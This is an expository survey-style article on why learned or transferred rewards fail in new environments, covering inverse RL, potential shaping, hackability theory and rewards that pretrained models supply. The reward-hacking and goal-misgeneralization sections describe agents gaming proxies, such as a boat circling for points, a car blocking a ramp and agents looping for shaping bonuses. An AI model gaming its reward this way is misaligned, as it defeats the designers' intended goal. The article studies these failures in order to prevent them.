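The learned reward works perfectly in the source building. In the target building, the robot gets a reward of 9 for turning right and enters the empty room, where nothing cancels that reward. It avoids the parcel because picking it up still carries a penalty of 9.

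Restricting a reward to states and actions therefore does not remove the uncertainty. Skalse and Abate show that the restriction rules out redistribution on its own, but that the shaping term from any potential can still be added to the reward once it is averaged over next states.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that ignored the robot's action could not give 9 for turning right and 0 for turning left, since the robot makes both choices at the same junction. Fu and colleagues used this idea to improve adversarial IRL. They built the discriminator from the function

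f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward that will be transferred to the new environment, and h is a potential that accounts for any shaping and is not transferred. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, the learned g equals the true reward plus a constant, and the learned h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. In the experiments, rewards learned under this restriction still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes in the dynamics, while methods without it failed.

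The guarantee needs the source dynamics to be "decomposable". Roughly, if we know the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state for every possible step, we must be able to work out the two functions separately. A robot that moves one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard at every step, without ever standing still, breaks this condition. It always alternates between black and white squares. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the learned reward adds −10 on every black square and 9 on every white one. From a white square, the additions are

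9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 9 − 0.729 × 10 + … = 0,

whatever route the robot takes. From a black square they always come to −10. The additions therefore have no effect on behaviour. If the robot can stand still in the new environment, however, it can stay on a white square and collect 9 per step, worth 90 in total. Fu and colleagues mention that letting the agent stay in place in the source environment is one way to meet the condition. The demonstrations would then show that the expert does not linger on white squares.

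Researchers disagree about how much this condition matters in practice. According to Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, several later studies found that adversarial IRL transferred poorly, and some researchers attributed this to decomposability being too idealised. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training algorithms instead. They propose a different condition, that P − I must have a rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They use random matrix theory to argue that large environments almost always meet this condition. They also report much better transfer when one type of learning algorithm recovers the reward in the source environment and another trains the agent in the target.

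The chessboard example casts doubt on the theoretical part of this argument. If the robot can eventually get from any square to any other, P − I has the required rank. Yet the additions of −10 and 9 fit the behaviour perfectly and still favour the wrong behaviour in a robot that can stand still. The rank condition can't be sufficient on its own, so showing that most environments meet it does not show that rewards will transfer.

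A state-only reward also cannot express a goal that concerns actions, such as saving fuel or not braking hard. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using outside knowledge to set part of the reward instead. For example, a designer may know that doing nothing earns zero reward in every state. This rules out every hidden potential except zero, since any other would give some do-nothing step a nonzero reward. Medical researchers might use records of past patients to set the average reward under standard care. Either assumption picks out a single reward, but it is the true one only if the assumption is correct.

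### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Someone who cannot make such assumptions can ask for more demonstrations in other environments. A few demonstrations in the building where the rooms have changed places would reveal the error, because an expert there would turn left more often than right, while the learned reward predicts almost all right turns.

Each environment leaves the reward uncertain by a different set of potentials, and the true reward must be consistent with all of them. To check whether two environments are enough, let E − γP be the matrix that turns a potential into the change it makes to the reward for each state and action (with the sign reversed). It has one column per state. Put the matrices for the two environments side by side. With |S| states, the condition is

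rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It can never reach 2|S|, because a constant potential changes every reward by the same amount in both environments. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the two environments share no other hidden change, and the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who credit the condition to Rolland and colleagues (2022), note that a reward known up to a constant transfers to any dynamics. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every step does not affect which policy is best. If the agent can end the episode, a designer has to be more careful, because a positive constant per step favours longer episodes.

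This reasoning assumes we know the experts' policies exactly, but real demonstrations only give estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much this matters using an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert's reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 otherwise. In one source environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

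The opposite reward, −1 for each step in state 1, fits the expert perfectly in the environment where actions have no effect. The rank condition holds for every β above 0, but when β is small, this reward also fits almost perfectly in the other environment. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the expert picks the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and the opposite reward predicts about 49.8%. Telling these apart reliably would take roughly 200,000 observed choices.

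In the target environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, where the agent can choose to stay or leave. An agent that maximises the opposite reward leaves every time. Starting in state 1, it collects the true reward on every second step, worth about 5.3, when staying would be worth 10. (These figures leave out the bonus for varied choices.)

The remedy that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose is to measure how different the two source environments are, instead of only checking whether they differ. The hidden changes that each environment allows form a flat space, like a plane through the origin, and one can measure the angles between two such spaces. The smallest angle is always zero because both contain the constants. The second-smallest, θ, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If each expert falls short of the best possible value under the learned reward by at most ε̂,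 then in any new environment the agent's policy falls short under the true reward by at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the allowed rewards and on the bonus for varied choices. When θ is small, halving it makes the possible loss four times as large. In the two-state example, θ shrinks along with β, which is why the opposite reward fits so well.

Demonstrations from only one environment can still guarantee approximate transfer to very similar dynamics. The possible loss grows with the largest angle between the old and new environments and with the range of rewards the program considers. This agrees with the calculation above, where limiting the size of the rewards to 10 kept the target average close to 1.

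These guarantees are too loose to use as numerical predictions. For the most common kind of bonus, the bound contains factors that grow exponentially as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, two actions, rewards of up to 1 and a bonus of standard weight, those factors alone multiply to about two trillion. The angle may still be a useful guide. In tests on a windy grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from one expert facing a north wind and another facing an east wind. They then used it in a south wind, and in still air with the effects of the actions switched round. When the winds in the source environments were stronger, the angle was wider and the learned reward transferred better.

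The program also needs a reasonable model of how the expert makes choices. Skalse and Abate prove that if the program assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any departure from it can stop the learned reward from preserving the best policies exactly. If the program assumes the usual noisy expert, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly when the assumed amount of noise is wrong, but this is not guaranteed for any other kind of mistake. When the reward only has to transfer approximately, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can allow for experts who are slightly worse than the model assumes by adding a further error term.

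### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Expert demonstrations take time and money, while changing the environment often takes little of either. A robotics laboratory can change an object's weight or a surface's friction, and a driving simulator can change road conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which of the available environments the expert should demonstrate in next.

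The program first goes through all the environments in turn, because it has too little information to choose between them. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how much each environment would reveal about the parts that are still uncertain, giving most weight to those that would affect behaviour in that environment. It then requests a demonstration where the gain is largest. In the junction example, it would soon stop requesting demonstrations in the original building, because every further one would leave the same potential undetected.

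Villin and colleagues prove that, after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This rate does not depend on how many environments there are. For an environment outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives, because the available environments might all fail to reveal the relevant part of the reward. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

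The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and that the degree of randomness in the expert's choices is also known. If the features leave out something that matters in the target environment, no choice of demonstrations will let the method learn how it affects the reward.

### A reward for making the goal disappear

A program can learn the wrong rule even when it is trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the true reward of each step in recordings of an expert. This should be easier than IRL, which has to infer the reward from behaviour.

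One task was a grid world, shown to the network as an image of 11 × 11 pixels. A goal marker appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent received a reward of 1 when it moved onto the marker, covering it, and 0 otherwise. The network was given the images from before and after each step. To apply the true rule, it would have to find the marker in the first image and check whether the agent covered it in the second.

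The researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the network's output and found that the output depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule: output 0 if a goal marker is visible after the step and 1 if none is. To test this, they created images that never occur in the task. When they removed the marker, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached anything. When they added a second marker and moved the agent onto one of them, the output was close to 0. With many markers, it was strongly negative.

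The two rules agree in the original task because the marker disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. A rule that rewards the marker's absence from view is a coarse abstraction that merges "the agent has reached the goal" and "there is no goal" into one abstract state. The training data contained no example of a missing goal, so the program could not learn from them that the two situations deserve different rewards. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about environments with very different reachable states, where the learned reward depends mostly on which rules the learning program is biased towards.

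A wrong rule does not always lead to wrong behaviour. Michaud and colleagues next put markers in both corners and trained new agents there. The learned reward was close to 0 when an agent reached a marker and slightly negative otherwise. So reaching a marker was still the best thing to do, and the agents did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

In the Atari game Seaquest, another network relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. Removing the score made the network's output much noisier, but agents trained on that output still did better than random play. They scored 540, down from 712 with the score visible. Agents trained on the true reward also dropped, from 1,746 to 934, which suggests that much of the first group's drop came from something other than the learned reward.

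Michaud and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a change that would make the grid reward fail completely. Suppose the grid contains an object that removes every goal marker when the agent touches it. Under the rule the network seems to have learned, an agent that touches the object gets a reward of 1 on that step and every later step, because no marker is visible. It would get more learned reward from removing the goal than from reaching it, while its true reward stayed at 0.

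## How is this related to reward hacking and other specification failures?

An agent is reward hacking if it removes goal markers because its learned reward is higher when none are visible. It scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the intended goal. Moving a reward to a new environment is only one cause of such failures. A reward can also be wrong for its original task, and an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is right. These failures need different fixes, so it helps to sort them by where the error arises.

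### Where the error enters

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a reward that was wrong from the start. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people think is about finishing the race quickly. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

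*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the boat as an example of shaping that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, though, the points were the whole reward. Replacing them with potential-based shaping would remove any gain from circling, but the agent would still need a separate reward for finishing. If it had none, someone would have to write a new task reward.

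A reward can also be adequate in its source task and wrong in its target task, like the bonus for entering the charger's room. OpenAI warns of a similar problem with a "common sense" reward that a program might infer from many racing games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty. An agent that uses this reward where leaving the road has worse consequences may treat it as a minor mistake, although the small penalty was right for every game that supplied the data.

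A proxy can measure part of the goal well but omit a side effect. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated an epidemic in which an agent chose how strict social-distancing rules should be. The proxy reward covered public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Agents with larger neural networks tightened the rules sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they did so when the public could see few signs of infection, which in reality might have caused unrest.

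Finally, an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. Going to the end had always earned as much as going to the coin in training, so the agents had no experience that distinguished the two goals.

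In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term only for agents that remain competent. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It got stuck when its view was upside down, which doesn't count as goal misgeneralization because the agent was no longer competent. The term does apply to what happened when a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert. The agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

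Shah and colleagues also distinguish the objective the designers intend, the objective they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes what the system does. In the boat, off-road penalty and epidemic examples, the designers used a different objective from the one they intended, whereas in CoinRun the agent's behaviour doesn't match the objective they used. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both mismatches can occur in one system.

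Other classifications sort failures by what the agent does. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories, but the boat example fits at least two of them, "specification gaming" and "proxy optimization". An advantage of sorting by where the error enters is that an experiment can check the classification.

### What retraining can show

To test whether the reward caused a failure, researchers can train a new agent in the same environments on a reward that fully expresses the intended goal. If the boat now finishes the race, the old reward was at fault. A new CoinRun agent would still run past a coin that had been moved, because the original agent was already trained on the intended reward. In that case, the training levels have to change instead. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels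 made agents much more likely to pursue it.

Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison in a grid world where an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but are useless once the monsters are gone. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes. It gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes with the same reward. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the difference. Since only the length of the training episodes had changed, the reward cannot have caused the difference.

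With a transferred reward, the result depends on where the new agent trains. In the charger's source building, an agent with the bonus would behave just like one with a perfect reward, so only retraining in the target building would expose the error.

A failed retraining is harder to interpret, because a reward for finishing a race is sparse and an agent might never learn from it. An easier check is to calculate how much of its training reward the agent earns in the environment where it misbehaves. The boat earns a lot, so its reward favours what it does, whereas the CoinRun agent earns little because it misses the coin.

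### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely optimise a proxy at all. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. An agent could then switch to a policy with a higher proxy return and a lower return under the intended reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A constant reward is unhackable with any other, but it is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial if every policy in the set has the same return.

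The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region where one can adjust the action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving it. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order. The set of all policies and the set of all nearly optimal policies both contain an open set, so the theorem applies even if we assume that the agent will learn well.

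The theorem holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action. For example, an agent might divide its time between places A, B and C, where the intended reward is 1 in A and B and 0 in C, and the proxy is 1 in A and 0 in B and C. If the agent moves 2% of its total time out of B and splits it equally between A and C, its average proxy reward rises by 0.01 and its average intended reward falls by 0.01. When small changes in every direction are possible, some change will raise the proxy reward and lower the intended one unless the two rewards rank all policies alike.

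The proxy in this example is a coarse reward that gives B and C the same value. It would be hackable even if B were worth only slightly more than C. Potential-based shaping does not make a reward hackable under the conditions of the policy invariance theorem.

### When it is safe to drop a distinction

A designer might hope for a proxy that is merely less detailed than the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues call a reward a simplification of another if it turns at least one strict preference between policies into a tie, never reverses a preference and keeps all existing ties. They illustrate the difficulty with a robot that decides whether to clean each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

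| Intended reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic over the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen |

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy reward can acceptably leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one detail that remains. Whether this condition holds depends on the house. The proxy that gives 1 for each clean room is safe where the kitchen is worth 2 but hackable where it is worth 3, so a designer can make the same proxy unsafe by moving it to a house with a dirtier kitchen.

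The safe cases also depend on the robot not choosing at random. With intended rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, suppose the robot can follow a policy that cleans the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing. This policy has an intended return of 1.8 and a proxy return of 0.9. Always cleaning the attic has an intended return and a proxy return of 1, so the proxy now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy, meaning one that does not rank all the policies alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.

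The 2026 paper also applies the idea to a change in dynamics, which is closer to the problem of transfer. It keeps the reward fixed and examines whether one policy can be better than another under one set of dynamics but worse under a second. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the ranking of policies is the same under both sets of dynamics or all policies are equally good under one of them. The conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy for a finite set of policies do not guarantee the equivalent for dynamics.

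The paper is about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. Using one reward in both a source building and a target building is similar, because the dynamics differ while the reward stays the same. A reversal between the two buildings doesn't necessarily mean that the reward is wrong, since the best policy also depends on the dynamics.

### Policies that training never reaches

Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, but an agent may never encounter that pair in training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that are no cause for concern. For example, a robot that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would get a low proxy reward and a very high intended reward, but training is very unlikely to produce such a robot. They suggest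 that later work should weight each reversal by how likely the agent is to encounter it.

Experiments partly support the objection. Of the nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues tested, four did not reduce the true reward, the one they took to express the intended goal. In the Atari game Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, while one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving and shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived much longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a project on language models that solve coding problems, the researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack their rewards through reinforcement learning.

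However, if training doesn't find a policy in the source task, that is only weak evidence that it won't find it in the target task, because what an agent discovers depends on the dynamics and on how thoroughly it searches. For example, a lagoon full of targets is harmless on a race course where no boat can reach it, but on a course where boats can, the same reward could lead an agent to stay there hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

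### Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Two years later, Pan and colleagues tested this by training agents with neural networks of different sizes on the same faulty proxy rewards. In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but it lengthened the average journey because the car on the ramp never arrived.

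The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Longer training, finer control and more accurate observations could also lower the true reward. In most cases the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated, even for the agents that did badly.

Greater competence can make matters worse when an agent has learned the wrong goal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a more accurate model of the environment's dynamics can lead such an agent to plan more effectively for the wrong outcome.

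In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why training on a proxy often raises the intended reward before lowering it. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The researchers represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face in whichever direction still increases the proxy.

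A much simplified version of the boat race shows how this can go wrong. Let x be the boat's progress round the course and y the amount of circling. Each unit of either hits one target, so the proxy is x + y, while the intended reward is x. A unit of progress takes twice as long as a unit of circling, and time is limited, so 2x + y can be at most 3. Starting from 0, training increases x and y together until the boat runs out of time at x = 1 and y = 1, where the proxy is 2 and the intended reward is 1. Giving up one unit of progress then frees enough time for two units of circling, so further training moves the boat along this limit to x = 0 and y = 3, where the proxy is 3 and the intended reward is 0.

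If each unit of progress hit three targets instead of one, the proxy would be 3x + y, and the agent would move along the limit in the other direction, towards more progress. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely it is that optimising the proxy will reduce the intended reward. But the policy changes direction at each new face it reaches, so further optimisation gives it more chances to lose intended reward.

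Karwowski and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of their experiments. They used small artificial environments and randomly generated rewards, so the figure doesn't estimate how often rewards written by people will fail. They also proved that training can avoid the fall if it stops once the proxy's rise per unit of change in the policy drops below a threshold. The threshold is sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the two rewards. In the boat example, θ is 45° and the threshold is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance before the turn and by 0.45 after it, so training stops at the turn, which is the best point on its path.

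Stopping early is cautious, and in tests it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also offers no protection if θ is too small. This is a serious limitation for transfer, because the angle reflects only the differences between rewards that can affect how policies compare, and the dynamics determine which differences those are. An angle estimated in one building may therefore be wrong in the next.

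### A correlation that breaks

Almost every useful proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore proposed a definition that separates reasonable proxies from bad ones. Their definition requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues', and uses it to prove that its repaired rewards are not hackable.

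Average speed is a proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated when people drive normally. The correlation fails when an agent blocks the ramps, which human drivers rarely do. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280, and training on average speed alone reduced it to −57,380. Adding a penalty for states and actions that were rare under the base policy raised the true reward to −1,150, better than the base policy and close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward.

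They also prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain is at least

(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, a χ² of 9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. With a χ² of 16, the true reward could fall by 0.5. And if the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does, there is no guarantee at all.

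Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In five environments, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But the correlation does not restrict the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

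Before a reward is transferred to a new task, agents have already trained on it and done what the designer wanted. But they did so only in states where the proxy and the intended goal happened to agree, as they did when the charger stood at the door. Optimisation led Laidlaw and colleagues' agents away from familiar states, whereas an agent in a new building may be in unfamiliar states from its first step.

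### Distribution shift or faulty specification?

One view is that this is ordinary distribution shift, in which a system trained on one kind of data does badly on another. Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization this way, and Shah and colleagues place it within the wider study of robustness. The description also fits Michaud and colleagues' network, which learned to reward the absence of a goal marker. This view suggests that more varied training, such as with the randomly placed coins, would help, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that designers will struggle to anticipate every kind of variation that matters.

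The other view is that the designer has specified the task wrongly. Krakovna and colleagues count both the reward and the choice of training environment as part of the specification. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. They attribute this to "a failure of abstraction", because the designer had made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, probably without noticing. Similarly, someone who reuses an old reward in a new building assumes that its labels still apply to the right situations.

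The two views imply different effects from more training in the target environment. Under ordinary distribution shift, training on new examples with correct labels repairs the system. But when a transferred reward is the only reward, it supplies the labels, so an agent can explore the new building until it knows the dynamics perfectly and will still stay in the room without charging. That agent's problem is a misspecified reward. If the reward came from a learned model, distribution shift may still explain how the model went wrong, and new demonstrations or human judgements from the target building could correct it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually have some range of behaviour in mind when they write a reward, so even a hand-written reward has something like training data.

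In some cases, the training reward does not determine which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That choice is wrong if the designer wanted lines, but correct if the designer wanted yellow objects. In every training maze, pursuing either goal earned the same reward.

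## What happens when pretrained models supply the reward?

A designer can use a pretrained model to judge the agent's progress instead of writing a reward or collecting demonstrations. The model may compare a camera image with a sentence describing the goal, write a reward function as code, or score one step of a mathematical argument. This is reward transfer because the model learned its standards from other data and applies them to a new task.

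A pretrained model also abstracts the scene in ways the designer did not choose. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels and splits it into square patches. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on a task where a robot must push a peg into a hole. At that resolution the peg is about seven pixels wide and fits inside one patch, so CLIP's score changes little as the peg goes in.

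### Judging progress from pictures

Zhang and colleagues turned CLIP's similarity scores into a reward. Their score for an image is

Φ = 0.7 × (similarity to the goal sentence) − 0.3 × (similarity to the episode's first image),

where the goal sentence might be "The cabinet drawer is fully open". They checked it on six recorded episodes, with four images from each, taken at the start, at the end and at two points between. The score always rose from the first image to the last. But it rose on only 13 of the 18 moves from one stage to the next, and it did best where the scene changed a lot, as when a drawer opens. A slower method, in which another model first described each image in words, got 12 of the 18 right. Its captions sometimes imagined progress, for example by describing the peg as "partially inserted" while it lay on the table.

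The full reward adds a bonus that grows with the score and with any rise since the previous step, but never turns negative when the score falls. The bicycle's reward had the same flaw. The robot also gets the bonus on every step it spends near the goal. If the score just short of the goal is 0.8, the default settings give about 0.37 per step for waiting there. In a task where finishing ends the episode, waiting could earn more reward than finishing. Zhang and colleagues don't report this problem in their test, where they added the reward to a hand-written one for a four-legged robot walking to a target. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often.

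Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a model's judgements only to build a potential. Their program takes two images from the agent's own experience and asks a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, which one is closer to the goal. It then fits a number r to each image so that

P(image i is preferred to image j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))).

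The potential is 0.9/(1 + exp(−r)), or 0 where the episode ends. It stays below the task reward of 1, so reaching the goal still gives a positive reward after the shaping term is subtracted.

Müller and Kudenko compared using r as a potential with adding r itself to the task reward. The two methods helped about equally when simulated robots had to open a window or a microwave. On three other tasks (pressing a button, turning on a burner and switching on a light), adding r directly interfered with learning, while the potential sped it up. When r is added directly, an agent in a state whose image the model scores too highly gets extra reward on every step it stays there. With a potential, the agent gets the increase once, on entering the state, and loses it on leaving.

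The models' judgements were often poor. They chose the right image 75% of the time for the microwave, 59% for the button and about 48% for opening a door or a drawer, where always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One of the two models picked the second image at least 80% of the time on every task, although each pair appeared in both orders. Even so, agents with the potential did slightly better on the door and drawer than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model's answers on the door task with artificial ones of known accuracy. When every answer was wrong, the agents still learned the task, though slowly at first.

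All these agents also received a correct signal of success from the simulator. A designer may turn to a vision-language model because no such signal exists, for example in a real kitchen with no sensor on the microwave door. A potential cannot define success on its own, so the model's output then has to serve as the task reward, and any errors in it become errors in the reward.

### Rewards that language models write

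In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and had it write a shaping reward as a short program. They trained agents with this reward, mostly in small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal.

The most damaging rewards included a bonus that the agent could collect on almost any step. One gave 0.02 for each move forward in DoorKey, so the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Other reward programs used the wrong numbers for actions or relied on information that the environment did not supply. In a few cases the bonuses were too small to matter.

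An agent that gets a bonus of 0.02 for each forward move can gain more by avoiding the goal than by reaching it for a reward of 1, because it can keep collecting the bonus until the episode ends. At the study's discount factor of γ = 0.99, moving forward on every step of a very long episode is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. An agent that circles and spends a fifth of its steps turning still gets about 1.6. If that agent is one step from the goal, stepping onto it gives about 1 and stops the bonuses. When the agent can collect a bonus on every step, delay becomes worthwhile once the bonus exceeds roughly (1 − γ) times the goal reward, which is 0.01 here. A bonus for picking up the key for the first time cannot build up in this way, though Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which route the agent prefers.

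They next let the language model revise its reward up to three times. After a trial run of 500 episodes, a program compared the agent's average reward with its success rate. If the reward was above 0.5 and the success rate below 20%, the program warned the model that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. To find out which part of this process helped, Wang and colleagues also tried giving the model less information for its revisions. The table gives average success rates for DoorKey and for KeyCorridor, another task with several stages.

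| Shaping reward | DoorKey (8 × 8) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using only reward and success figures | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using figures and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using figures, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, most of the gain came with the list of common mistakes, which does not depend on the agent's behaviour. The extra gain from the diagnosis was not statistically significant on either task. In a stricter comparison, three language models had the list and a complete description of the environment from their first attempt. Across these models and the same two tasks, revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the improvement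 may therefore come from good instructions at the start.

Shaping could also lower the success rate. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, the rate fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with the first attempt at shaping, then rose to 54.4% after revision. The diagnosis also depends on having a measure of success. Two running and hopping tasks had no such measure, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

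### Scoring the steps of an argument

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The state is the question plus the text so far, and an action is the next step of the solution. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, for example 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, and it gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it.

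A process reward scores each step. It usually comes from a process reward model, a language model trained on solutions with every step marked right or wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these marks show whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path.

The difference matters when training adds up the scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, marked a step as correct if another model continuing from it reached the right answer in at least one of eight attempts. By this test, an empty remark counts as a correct step if the other model can still complete the solution after it. They then trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a reward for the right answer plus the sum of the step scores.

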